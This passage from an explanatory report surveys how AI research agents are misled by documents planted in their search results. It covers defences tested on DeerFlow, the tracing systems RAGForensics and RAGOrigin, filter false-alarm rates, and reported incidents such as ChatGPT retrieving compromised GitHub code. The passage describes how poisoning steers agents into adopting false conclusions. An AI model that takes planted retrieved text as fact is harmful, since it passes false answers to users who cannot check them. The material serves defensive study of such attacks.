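The contrast is weak evidence because Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that all five models had identified as misleading. The perfect score in the focused checks follows from that selection, so it doesn't show that the models would recognise a typical planted paper. The contrast still shows that being able to recognise a false document isn't enough if the agent never checks. The agents' models were also weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

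Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. In the first, they prompted the agent to treat everything it retrieved as unverified until other evidence supported it. In the second, another agent ran new searches to check each claim in the finished report.

| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion, across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Prompt before the research | 37–57% |
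| Check of the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The second agent searched the same contaminated results as the first, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation. That may be why, for one of the three models, using both defences was worse than using either alone. A checker that used a separate corpus might do better, unless the planted documents were in both.

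### Tracing a wrong answer

If a false answer gets past every check, an operator can still find the documents responsible and remove them before another user asks the same question. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this called RAGForensics. When a user reports a wrong answer, the system repeats the search and asks a language model whether each of the top five documents pushes the reader towards that answer. It sets aside those that do and searches again until it has five acceptable documents.

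RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of documents correctly across three collections and three kinds of attack, and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. It remained accurate with up to 40 planted texts per question and against attackers who knew how it worked and tried to disguise their texts. It adds little work because it examines only documents related to a complaint. With five planted texts in the results, it would make about ten model calls.

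RAGForensics finds the documents that support a reported answer, whether or not that answer is wrong. If a competitor reported a correct verdict on the battery coating as wrong, the method would probably flag the genuine papers behind it. Someone therefore has to establish that the answer is wrong before deleting anything. Where the evidence is disputed, that may be harder than finding the documents.

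RAGForensics also depends on users noticing errors. A user can easily spot a wrong answer about who won a football match, but someone who asks an evaluator about an unfamiliar battery coating usually can't tell if the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues add that the system can't trace attacks meant to cause random errors instead of one chosen answer.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) describes a later tracing system, RAGOrigin, which narrows the search to a few dozen texts and scores how responsible each one is. Its tests may have been easier than real cases. Kumar and Sahaym found the user's question in all 500 planted texts they examined, but in none of 9,500 genuine texts.

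### Detection outside the laboratory

Researchers have tested all of these poisoning defences mainly on texts they planted themselves, which usually made up a large share of the results. Planted documents are probably much rarer in practice, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. On the easier texts, RAGuard caught about 81% of planted documents and removed 9.8% of genuine ones. If one in 1,000 retrieved documents were planted, a filter with those rates would remove about 120 genuine documents for every planted one it caught.

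No public account seems to describe a filter of this kind catching a real poisoning attempt in a live AI research tool. In the known cases, people noticed the problem. Forum moderators used their own judgment when they suspected a fake thread about cholesterol, and *Nature* reported on the invented eye disease after its creators planted it as a test. Zhou and colleagues mention an attack in which ChatGPT retrieved compromised code from the code-sharing site GitHub and someone lost about $2,500. A social media post made the attack public.

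The improvement at Consensus is the clearest measured success in a deployed tool, but it concerned papers that journals had already identified as unreliable. Operators may well catch planted documents without announcing it, since publishing the details would help attackers adapt. So outsiders can't tell whether the lack of reported cases means attacks are rare, companies deal with them quietly, or nobody notices them.
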